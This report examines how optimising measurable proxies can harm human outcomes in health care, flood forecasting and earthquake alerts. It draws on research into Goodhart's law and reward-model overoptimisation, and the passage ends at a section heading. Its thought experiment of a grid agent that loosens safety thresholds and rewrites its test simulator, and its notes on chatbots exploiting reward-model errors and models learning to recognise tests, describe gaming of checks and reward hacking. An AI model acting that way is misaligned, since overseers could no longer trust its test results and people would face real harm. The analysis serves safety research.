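# Optimising for measured data versus human outcomes in high-stakes uses of AI

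## What is measured, what is optimised and what people need

Most AI systems that forecast, classify or rank are trained on past records. Training adjusts a model until its outputs closely match those records, as scored by a formula, and developers then test the model on records not used in training. The people who depend on the model usually want something that the records capture only in part. For example, a family living beside a river wants to reach high ground before a flood, but the model behind the flood warning was trained to predict the readings of a river gauge. A proxy is a measurable quantity, such as the gauge reading, that stands in for the human outcome people care about, meaning what happens to them (survival, health, income, time to reach safety).

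Proxies mostly move together with the outcomes they stand for, and nobody could train these systems without proxies. But a common argument in AI safety is that the difference between proxy and outcome can lead to very large losses when the stakes are high. Disaster response and climate adaptation are fair tests of that argument because agencies in these fields already act on machine predictions, and lives depend on what the agencies do.

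### From data to outcome

Seven links connect a record to a person. In a flood-warning service they look like this:

1. Data: gauges, satellites and old reports supply the records.
2. Label: this is the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, say the day's highest water level.
3. Loss function: a formula scores the model's errors, often by averaging their squares, and training tries to make the score small.
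4. Prediction: the trained model gives a level for tomorrow, or a probability that the river will pass the flood mark.
5. Decision: an official, or an automatic rule, turns that number into a yes or a no.
6. Action: phones ring, buses arrive, and people leave or stay.
7. Outcome: people come through safely, or they do not.

Proxies enter mainly at the first three links, before the model makes a forecast. Maria Haas, a data-protection researcher writing on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes the problem at the first link. Satellite images, phone records and social media posts from disaster zones may cluster where the press and donor-funded projects have been, and a model trained on them may then associate urgency with past visibility instead of need. Haas presents this as a risk without measuring a case of it, and adds that human assessors have blind spots too.

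At the third link, a plain average gives a half-metre error on a quiet day the same weight as a half-metre error on the day of the flood. Proxies can appear again near the end of the chain, for instance when an agency counts the warnings it sent instead of the people who got out. The best evidence, however, is about the label.

### A label that recorded cost

American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are scarce, so the health systems use software to identify patients for them. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and training label of one such commercial product, along with the medical records of the patients it scored. Outsiders rarely get this data. By industry estimates,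 tools of this kind scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

The study followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs but excluding race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital used that prediction as a score for need. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for their patients above the 55th percentile.

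The algorithm predicted its own label, cost, well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The score was well calibrated for both groups, meaning that predicted and actual costs agreed on average at each level of the score. For probabilities, calibration means that events forecast with probability p happen about a fraction p of the time.

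However, a score is calibrated for a particular quantity, and this one was not calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney tests also showed that Black patients were sicker. The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicted cost accurately would understate how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues attributed the lower spending to barriers to getting care and worse interactions with doctors, based on earlier research rather than a test of their own.

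In the study's most quoted result, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, not from a relabelled model. The researchers replaced a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient from below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Separately, they trained three new models that differed only in the label, and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

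| Label | Black share of top group | Share of all costs in top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label alone therefore nearly doubled the Black share, a large effect but well short of the simulated one. A buyer who compared the three models on how accurately they predicted cost would have chosen the first. The industry did compare algorithms this way, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction as its accuracy metric in a review of ten widely used ones. Enrolment, which depended mostly on doctors' decisions, did not correct the problem either. Enrolled patients were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% for a random draw of patients with the same scores,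 and chance could easily explain that difference. Picking the same number of patients by worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

All these figures describe who got onto a list. Nobody measured whether the extra patients would have lived longer or better for being on it. That would require estimating the treatment effect, the difference an action makes to a person's outcome compared with not taking it. Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain most, which may well be true, but sickness is still a proxy for benefit. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since patients who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. *RISED* (2026), a framework for auditing medical algorithms before deployment, aims to address this by requiring a measure of need from outside the training pipeline and ruling out records of service use that reflect the same barriers to access.

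### What followed

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and the company and the researchers set out to build the change into a later version. On 25 October 2019, according to Government Technology, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that its algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it.

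Under a federal rule of May 2024 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), health-care organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Because this duty depends on a tool's inputs, a badly chosen label is not enough to trigger it. The algorithm of 2019 had no race variable and would be covered only because it used age and sex. In July 2026 HHS, the federal health department, ended liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act for unequal effects without intent, the kind of effect the 2019 study found. The announcement does not mention the duty on decision tools, which rests on a different statute.

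Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, asked what a developer can do when cost is the only available label. Using the synthetic version of the hospital data that the 2019 team had released, they trained one cost model on 150 inputs and another on 128, with past spending and demographics left out of the second. They then counted how many patients with at least three chronic diseases in the following year each model would enrol. The smaller model found more of them at every programme size, and also enrolled more Black patients. Past spending helps predict future spending, but it also partly reflects access to care, so the extra inputs improved the model's cost predictions while making it worse at finding sick people.

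Analysts who mark damaged buildings on overhead images face the same difficulty in choosing a label as developers of medical algorithms. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) raises this difficulty for actuaries and warns that predicting a recorded target well does not show that the target represents what its users meant.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. People then have a reason to do whatever raises the measure, even if it does nothing for the underlying goal. In the hospital case, spending was a skewed measure of need even before anyone ranked patients by it, and there is no suggestion that doctors ran up bills to win places. Formal results on proxies concern what happens when a strong optimiser targets a measure that differs from the goal in this way.

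### When to act on a forecast

A good label still leaves the decision open. Suppose that protecting a place costs C whether or not the flood comes, and that a flood which finds it unprotected costs L. If the probability of a flood is p, acting costs C and waiting costs pL on average. Acting is cheaper when pL is greater than C, that is, when

p > C/L.

This ratio is the decision threshold. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) takes the case where C is a tenth of L, so the user should act whenever the probability exceeds 10%. A 15% chance of a flood gives this user good reason to act, even though the flood will probably not happen. Different users need different thresholds, which is an argument for ensemble forecasts. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time whose spread expresses uncertainty. The share of the set that shows a flood serves as a probability, and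 each user can apply their own threshold to it. With a single forecast, the user can only act on whether it predicts a flood, as NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* points out.

Suppose traders can clear a riverside market for $10,000, and would lose $100,000 if it flooded while full. Clearing it is worthwhile on average when the probability of a flood is above 10%. Over 100 days, 80 are dry and 20 are wet, and the river floods on four of the wet days. Two forecasting services both give a flood probability of zero on every dry day. On every wet day, the first gives 32% and the second gives 8%.

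A very common way to score a forecasting service is to take the average squared difference between its probability and what happened, counting a flood as 1 and no flood as 0. Both services score 0.0349, so they are equally good by this measure. But traders who follow the first service clear the market 20 times and spend $200,000, while those who follow the second never clear it and lose $400,000.

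Which service is better depends on C and L, and average error includes neither. If clearing the market cost $25,000, the threshold would be 25%. Traders following the first service would still leave on all 20 wet days, spending $500,000 to avoid $400,000 of losses. A calibrated service would forecast 20% on wet days, because four of the 20 had floods, and both sets of traders would make the cheaper choice by following it. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, says that probability forecasts in general reach their full value only if they are reliable in this sense, which may take some recalibration.

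Some popular scores do not measure calibration at all. All three services ranked wet days above dry days, so a score based only on ranking would rate them the same. Glahn (2004) criticised the ROC, a curve that compares hit rates with false-alarm rates, because it can make poorly calibrated forecasts look as good as well-calibrated ones. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, had already distinguished a forecast's quality, meaning its match with observations, from its value, meaning its benefit to people who use it to make decisions. Murphy also warned that when quality is measured by a single number, value need not rise steadily with it.

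The cost-loss rule simplifies by assuming that acting prevents the whole loss, that one loss does not make the next one worse, and that people keep heeding warnings after false alarms. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds penalties for compounding losses and fading trust, and finds that a forecast's value depends heavily on the assumptions about compounding.

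### What makes the stakes high

In this report, a use of AI is high-stakes when three conditions hold, each of which weakens a different safeguard: most of the harm falls in a few events, nobody can undo it, and feedback on errors comes slowly or never. Involving large sums or important people is not enough.

Rare extremes, called tail events, may cause most of the total harm, but a model's average error barely reflects its mistakes in predicting them. If a river model's prediction is two metres too low on one catastrophic day in 10,000, that mistake adds only a fifth of a millimetre to its average absolute error.

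The cost-loss rule compares average costs, which assumes that good years can offset bad ones. That is reasonable for market stock, but much less reasonable when the harm is irreversible, as with deaths or a loss that ruins a household before the good years arrive. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) therefore considers extreme total losses as well as the expected loss.

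Feedback usually lets developers correct a mediocre proxy. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature can be checked against a thermometer the next day, so a developer who has chosen badly soon finds out. In the hospital case, the feedback that arrived each year was misleading. Patients who got less care also cost less, so the new claims agreed with the old scores. An outside team found the error only by comparing those scores with blood tests and diagnoses.

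## Why optimising a proxy can end in large losses

When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues gave their cost model more inputs, it got better at predicting spending and worse at finding sick people. The effect was modest. Many AI safety researchers expect the same pattern to end in catastrophe once a system is powerful enough. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers cannot measure everything people care about, so they give the system a proxy.
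2. Hard enough optimisation breaks the connection between the proxy and the outcome.
3. From then on, more optimisation makes the outcome worse, instead of merely failing to improve it.
4. Nobody stops the system while the losses are still small.
5. Therefore a strong optimiser with a fixed proxy eventually causes large losses.

Few people dispute the first premise. Even the best label in the hospital study, a count of chronic conditions, was a proxy. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes several ways a proxy can fall short. It may leave out things that matter, include them all with the wrong weights, or measure something else that is merely correlated with the goal, as medical spending is with sickness. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) add that a trained model satisfies its own loss function only approximately, because its data, size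 and computing time are finite. Even a perfect objective would therefore produce a slightly different system from the one its designers intended.

The other premises are much more contentious.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that can break the connection between a proxy and a goal.

Noise alone is enough to cause *regressional* Goodhart. If a score equals quality plus luck, choosing the highest scores selects for both. An agency that tests fifty flood models over one season and buys the top scorer will probably find that it does worse the next season than it scored in the test. The model will still be better than average. Every imperfect measure has this problem, which makes choosing by score less beneficial but not harmful.

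*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches conditions in which the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. An engineer who learned from ordinary storms how readings relate to damage would then underestimate the damage from the worst storms.

In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the measure changes its relationship to the goal. For example, a developer might use a model of wind speeds to choose a windy valley and fill it with windmills. The windmills slow the wind, so the model's estimate of the available power is now too high.

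*Adversarial* Goodhart requires other agents with goals of their own. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

Listing the ways a proxy can fail does not show that proxies usually fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws on the same four mechanisms and notes that they do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always hurts. The result depends largely on the measure and on what the optimiser can do. For example, a river does not respond to forecasts, so a flood model is more likely to fail because of noise or unfamiliar extremes than because of gaming. The second premise is therefore true of many proxies but not all. Even a proxy that fails might only become useless, so the argument still needs a reason why optimising it would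 cause large losses.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

The best-known reason comes from a mathematical model by two computer scientists at Berkeley, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. It has five parts:

- The state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people want more of each. Their overall utility, U, rises whenever any attribute rises.
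- Resources are limited. Every increase in an attribute uses some up, so at the limit more of one thing means less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L.
- The system changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does include. That would increase the proxy, so the process could not yet have converged.

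Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Four attributes matter: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put revenue and engagement in the proxy because the other two are hard to measure. Suppose that the floor is zero and that the service starts with high diversity and well-being. One possible path looks like this:

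| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy and utility rise together, so early results would look reassuring. After utility peaks, it falls while the proxy keeps rising. The last step adds 0.14 to the proxy and removes all remaining diversity and well-being.

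The fall from 18 to 14 is small, and it stops there because nothing can drop below zero. The main theorem concerns lower floors and requires a condition called compactness. For any level of utility, the set of states that resources allow and that people rate at or above that level must be compact. This roughly means that nobody can push the world indefinitely in any direction without running out of resources or falling below the level. If the condition holds, then for every incomplete proxy and every level of utility, however low, there is a floor low enough that optimisation ends at or below that level, so the losses can be arbitrarily large. If the condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy to which this result does not apply.

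A simpler condition, based mainly on diminishing returns, guarantees compactness. The utility gained per unit of resources must shrink towards zero as an attribute grows. Utility and resource use must also each be a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and the resources needed for one more unit of an attribute must never become negligible.

An example of Neth's with two attributes shows how little the proxy has to gain for the loss to be enormous. Let x be happiness and y beauty, with utility x + y and the resource limit

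2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The system optimises a proxy that counts only happiness, while utility also depends on beauty. If beauty cannot fall below 0, happiness and utility both end at 4.25. If beauty can fall to −100, happiness ends at 4.32 and utility at about −96. The system destroys 100 more units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness because its objective gives beauty no weight.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies. One is to hold every attribute that the proxy omits at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy then raises utility too, provided the attributes in the proxy are weighted correctly. The recommender would keep diversity and well-being at 6, bring the other two attributes to 3.7 each, and reach a utility of 19.5.

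The other remedy is to let a person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the system off. At each interval the proxy should contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources. In the recommender, these are the attributes in shortest supply, so revenue and engagement are the right choice at the start, and utility rises. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should switch the system off. This works only if the system never wastes resources and changes the world slowly compared with the person's reactions. If it may waste resources, the only plan with a guarantee is to switch it off immediately. If the two remedies are combined, so that the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes and everything else stays fixed, the process converges on the best possible state.

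### Which assumptions carry the result

Neth accepts that omitted attributes end at their floors, but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for proving harm. It is too weak in one respect, because the theorem only describes what would happen if the floors were low. In the example with a floor of zero, optimising the proxy leads to a utility of 4.25. That is a loss for a world that starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, and so a utility of 6, but a gain for one that starts with 2 of each and a utility of 4.

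The compactness condition is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Rescaling x + y to run from 0 to 1 violates the condition, yet the optimiser still sacrifices all the beauty. This objection matters for disasters because the harm they can cause is limited. A flood, for example, can't kill more people than are in the area.

Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Completely optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they started, though not arbitrarily worse off. The world that starts at 3 and 3 satisfies this condition, unlike the world that starts at 2 and 2. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that at least one omitted attribute is above its floor in the best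 possible state. Optimising the proxy then misses the best state but may still improve on the present.

Actual Balance is a more convincing basis for the third premise because anyone can ask whether it holds in a particular case. For example, a district with perfect flood forecasts and no working phones would probably be worse off than it is now. But whether a system that optimises forecasts would ever take the phones away depends on two assumptions that Neth's version shares with the original.

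One assumption is that every improvement makes something else worse. A reader who commented on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a 2023 post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, objected that this rules out improving several things at once, which clearly does happen. For example, a new road can let ambulances reach a village and help its farmers get their crops to market.

The theorem's other assumption is that the system controls the attributes its proxy omits, and keeps optimising until it has traded them all away. A model that forecasts tomorrow's water level has almost no control over those attributes. Neth notes that a lack of control might prevent proxy failure, and that the results describe the long run, not how soon proxy failure begins. This seriously limits the theorem's relevance to most current forecasting tools. The theorem applies much more naturally to an agent that sets budgets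 or runs infrastructure.

### How wrong the proxy can be

A system can also fail without sacrificing anything to raise its score, if its measure is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Let V be the true value of an option, X the error in measuring it, and U = V + X the score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine what happens to V when only options scoring above a threshold are accepted and the threshold keeps rising. The result depends on the tail of the error's distribution. Large values become rare very quickly in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, while in a heavy-tailed one, such as that of financial returns, the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows.

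The table compares light-tailed error, which follows a normal distribution, with heavy-tailed error, which follows a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The true value is normally distributed and independent of the error. The true value and both kinds of error have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Options that score at least | Average true value, light-tailed error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
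|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.15 |

With light-tailed error, an option that scores 20 most likely has both high value and high error, so true value stays at about half the score. With heavy-tailed error, a score of 20 almost always comes from a very large error on an option of ordinary value. At a threshold of 2, however, the two cases look nearly the same, so a developer who tested only gentle selection would not find out which kind of error the measure had.

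Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both patterns. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as selection gets stronger, the average true value of the selected options returns to what it would be with no selection. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

"Catastrophic" is a misleading word for the bad case. Another commenter on the 2023 post objected that ending up where you started is not a catastrophe, and the reply was that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting", where a model loses a skill it had. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use clearer terms, calling Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. The heavy-tailed column in the table is an example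 of the weak law.

Optimising a proxy causes harm only if the proxy's error and the true value depend on each other. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which the largest errors occur mainly among the worst options. In one version, true value has a minimum of 0 and averages 1 across all options, but it averages only about 0.0025 among those that score above 20 on the proxy. In this family of examples, true value falls faster when the tail is lighter, so knowing how heavy the tail is isn't enough to predict harm.

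Developers train chatbots to score well on a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response, and penalise them for straying far from their original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examines whether this penalty keeps a chatbot where the predicted ratings are accurate, as developers hope. It may not if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a chatbot behaves as before 99.9% of the time, and in the other 0.1% gives a worthless response that the reward model overrates by 10,000 points. Its average score rises by 10, although its behaviour has barely changed.

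Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, and found scores consistent with light-tailed errors. This is only partly reassuring, because earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that optimising hard against small reward models lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments were not independent of quality. They also give an example in which reducing the errors on the best options makes selection worse. In it, the best options have no error and only middling options have light-tailed errors. High scores then come almost entirely from middling options with large errors, so raising the score threshold eventually stops increasing true value.

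The third premise therefore holds only under some conditions. Optimisation does harm if it takes resources from something people need, or if the worst options are the most overestimated. Otherwise it may just waste effort, or it may work well.

### Whether anyone stops in time

People usually stop doing something that is hurting them. Neth proposes a similar strategy called "chill optimization", in which people build the best proxy they can, optimise it, stop when things start to get worse, and try a better one. This is far less demanding than updating the proxy by sensitivity, which requires people to measure every attribute and its contribution to utility. Neth notes that people who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

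Stopping in time still requires people to notice the decline and find its cause. The system's effects may appear late. An unrelated event, such as a natural disaster, may also make life worse while the system helps, or something else may improve life while the system does harm. These difficulties are greatest in high-stakes uses, where the first clear sign of failure may be a harm that stopping the system cannot undo, such as a flood that destroys a town.

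Maier and colleagues conclude that optimisation of general-purpose AI should be limited on principle, because nobody can calculate beforehand where a proxy will fail. They go further and argue that harmful failure is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. Not knowing where a proxy will fail is a good reason for a safety margin, but it isn't evidence that the point of failure is close, and the formal results allow for many proxies that remain reliable.

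*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a stronger defence of the fourth premise. In its model, utility stays between −1 and 1, so the argument does not depend on unlimited losses. A very capable agent knows how the world works and chooses the plan with the highest proxy score. Only the information about human preferences that the designer put into the proxy keeps that plan safe, and Marklund and colleagues prove a minimum for how much is necessary. The minimum grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. It also grows as any particular outcome becomes less likely to be achievable, because the designer must then specify many alternatives. They suggest that the designer of a realistic software agent might have to supply millions or billions of terabytes.

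In one thought experiment, an agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. An engineer could forbid either trick after seeing it, but nobody can list all such tricks in advance, and the first one to succeed might cause a catastrophic blackout.

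The proof's weak point is its assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is terrible can infer nothing about the next. An extension gives all outcomes within a cluster the same value but keeps different clusters independent. Human preferences surely generalise better than that, since someone who objects to one blackout will probably object to others.

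Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even with very little information about human preferences, there is a proxy that improves on the starting point when optimised to some limited degree. Simple or random behaviour is safe in their model, and they acknowledge that most known cases of systems exploiting a faulty objective have been benign. Catastrophe in their sense requires great competence, including the ability to choose plans and carry them out, which a flood model that only reports a water level lacks.

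### When an average hides the harm

A flood model can still contribute to a disaster through a different failure, which people often confuse with the one above. This invented table compares two models that forecast the peak water level in 1,000 high-water events. Within each row, every event has the same error.

| Kind of event | Number | Error, model A | Error, model B | Deaths with A | Deaths with B |
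|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 900 | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 0 | 0 |
| Serious | 95 | 0.2 m | 0.3 m | 5 | 15 |
| Catastrophic | 5 | 2.0 m | 0.5 m | 1,000 | 100 |
| All events | 1,000 | 0.119 m on average | 0.211 m on average | 1,005 | 115 |

A buyer who compares average errors will choose model A, and 890 more people will die. Model A also has the lower mean squared error, 0.033 against 0.046. The five catastrophic events account for about 8% of model A's total error but 99.5% of the deaths.

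Average error was never a good guide to deaths in this district, even though nobody gamed the measure and no powerful optimiser pushed it too far.

A proxy that fails under optimisation pressure needs different remedies from a misleading average. Such a proxy works until people or software optimise it too hard, so it helps to optimise less, change the proxy, or check the results against a measure that nobody has optimised. None of this fixes a misleading average, and training model A less hard would only make the model worse. Its developer should score catastrophic events separately or weight errors by the harm they cause, and could then optimise the new score hard. The hospital algorithm had a different fault, because its label was skewed in ordinary cases as well as extreme ones.

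Both failures can occur in one system. A developer who tunes a model for average error may gain accuracy on minor floods by giving up accuracy on catastrophic ones. Fixing one failure can also cause the other. Capping a reward is one way to avoid the heavy-tailed problem, because it prevents a single extreme overestimate from dominating the reward. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to take huge losses into account.

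### Societies that pursue what they can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, extends the argument about optimisation pressure from single systems to whole societies in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that win votes, but it cannot use this method to find out whether a vote for its candidate would help create the kind of society the voter wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue easily measured goals and how well they can pursue other goals, because it lets them search through enormous numbers of strategies for whatever they can measure.

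In the essay's examples, police forces would reduce complaints and make people feel safer, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Companies would increase profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Laws would seem to address problems while making them harder to see.

For a while people would notice such failures and improve the measures. As the system became more complicated, they would need automated help to do this, and that help would itself be optimised for something easy to measure. Christiano thinks people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for some time.

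Christiano offers no data for this scenario. Institutions have long pursued bad targets and have often corrected them. The main question is whether people can keep repairing measures faster than AI helps others exploit them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedy also depends on speed, since it works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for a person to respond. Christiano adds that the people meant to respond may get their information from institutions that are optimising how things look. For example, a disaster agency that measures itself by the number of warnings it issues could appear to improve every year without evacuating anyone sooner.

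### Proxies that are good enough

An obvious objection is that people cannot do without proxies and that most proxies work. Neth grants that proxies let people make decisions when true value is too complicated to measure, and offers a way to compare using a proxy with pursuing the true goal. In the example with happiness and beauty, the best possible utility is 6.64, and optimising happiness alone gives 4.25. If finding and pursuing the true goal would reduce utility by more than the difference, about 2.4, the proxy is the better choice. Not optimising at all can be better than either, since optimising the proxy raised utility when happiness and beauty both started at 2 but lowered it when both started at 3.

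The objection succeeds against any claim that proxies are bad in general. It is a weaker defence of a proxy already in use, because a measure that was good enough when an agency adopted it may not stay that way. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco agree that measurement is useful and ask how oversight can keep working as its measures degrade. Their example of a company adapting to a test instead of to its purpose is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and changed the engine's behaviour until the test was over. They argue that AI models can learn to do this without anyone telling them to.

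Gasser and colleagues want regulators and auditors to examine the tests themselves continuously and learn from how they fail, whereas the usual response is to replace a spoiled test with a harder one. They recommend using several measures that constrain one another instead of a single overall score, using evaluators with different incentives, and retiring every major evaluation framework on a set date unless someone shows that it still works. One warning sign is a benchmark score that keeps improving while real-world results do not, but few organisations are in a position to see it. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from NIST, the American standards institute, which found that testing before release had become sophisticated while monitoring after release remained underdeveloped.

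The mathematics does not support the claim that all metrics decay under enough pressure, because a proxy with independent, light-tailed errors keeps working. The accompanying advice does not depend on that claim, since nobody can tell from a few early tests which kind of proxy they have.

This advice has two difficulties. The first is that checking whether a measure still tracks the outcome requires measuring the outcome, and people use a proxy because that is hard to do. But the check can be much less frequent than the routine measurement, and more expensive. A hospital cannot give every patient a full examination each month, but a single audit of nearly 50,000 patients' records was enough to show that cost was a poor measure of need. The second difficulty is that reviewers would be looking for a measure that has become less accurate, and an average can be misleading from the start. Model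 A would pass its annual review in any year without a catastrophic flood. To find its fault before such a flood, a reviewer would have to test it separately on the worst events on record, however few there are.

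## Phone earthquake alerts in Turkey, February 2023

The flood model was hypothetical, but Google's Android Earthquake Alerts is a real warning system that has a small typical error and failed in a catastrophe. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey at 04:17 on 6 February 2023, and another large one followed about nine hours later. Together they killed more than 55,000 people. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, published in July 2025, reports that about 10 million people were close enough to the first earthquake that they should have received Google's strongest warning, but Google sent only 469 of these warnings.

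### How the alerts work

An earthquake sends out a fast, weak P-wave and a slower S-wave that does more of the damage. Most phones can detect both with an accelerometer, the sensor used to rotate the screen when the phone is turned sideways. When a phone that is plugged in and lying still registers a sudden tremor, it sends the reading and its rough location to a Google server. The server checks whether the reports from many phones fit the pattern of an earthquake. If they do, it estimates where the earthquake began and its magnitude, or size at the source.

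From these estimates the server calculates how strongly the ground will shake in each area. If the estimated magnitude is at least about 4.5, it sends one of two alerts:

- Be Aware goes to places where it expects weak or light shaking. It looks like any other notification, and a phone set to Do Not Disturb stays silent.
- Take Action goes to places where it expects moderate or stronger shaking. It fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm, even on Do Not Disturb.

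Messages travel much faster than seismic waves, so people some distance from an earthquake can get an alert before the shaking reaches them. Dedicated seismic networks also make such alerts possible, but many countries at risk cannot afford one. In *Android Earthquake Alerts* (2025), the Google engineer Marc Stogaitis writes that the number of people with access to earthquake warnings has risen from 250 million in 2019 to 2.5 billion, largely because of phone-based alerts.

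Estimating the magnitude is difficult because the server must do it while the earthquake is still happening. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) lists the server's successive estimates for a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara, 75 km from Istanbul, in April 2025. The last column below is a rough calculation based on the speed of 3 to 3.5 km per second that Mousavi gives for strong seismic waves in *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* (Simon, 2026).

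| Seconds after the start | Estimated magnitude | Be Aware radius | Take Action radius | Distance the S-wave had travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 4.83 | 70 km | 0 km | 16–19 km |
| 8.9 | 5.03 | 92 km | 10 km | 27–31 km |
| 10.9 | 5.58 | 234 km | 14 km | 33–38 km |
| 12.7 | 5.82 | 329 km | 28 km | 38–44 km |
| 17.1 | 6.04 | 365 km | 29 km | 51–60 km |

The first estimate came early enough to help, but it was far too low. Twelve seconds later the estimate was nearly right, but by then the S-wave had probably passed everyone in the Take Action zone. Waiting for more data is worst for the people nearest the epicentre, who usually face the worst shaking. Deciding when to send an alert is even harder in large earthquakes, because a fault takes time to rupture and, as Mousavi told Simon, nobody can estimate the final magnitude precisely until the rupture has finished.

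### A magnitude 7.8 estimated below 5

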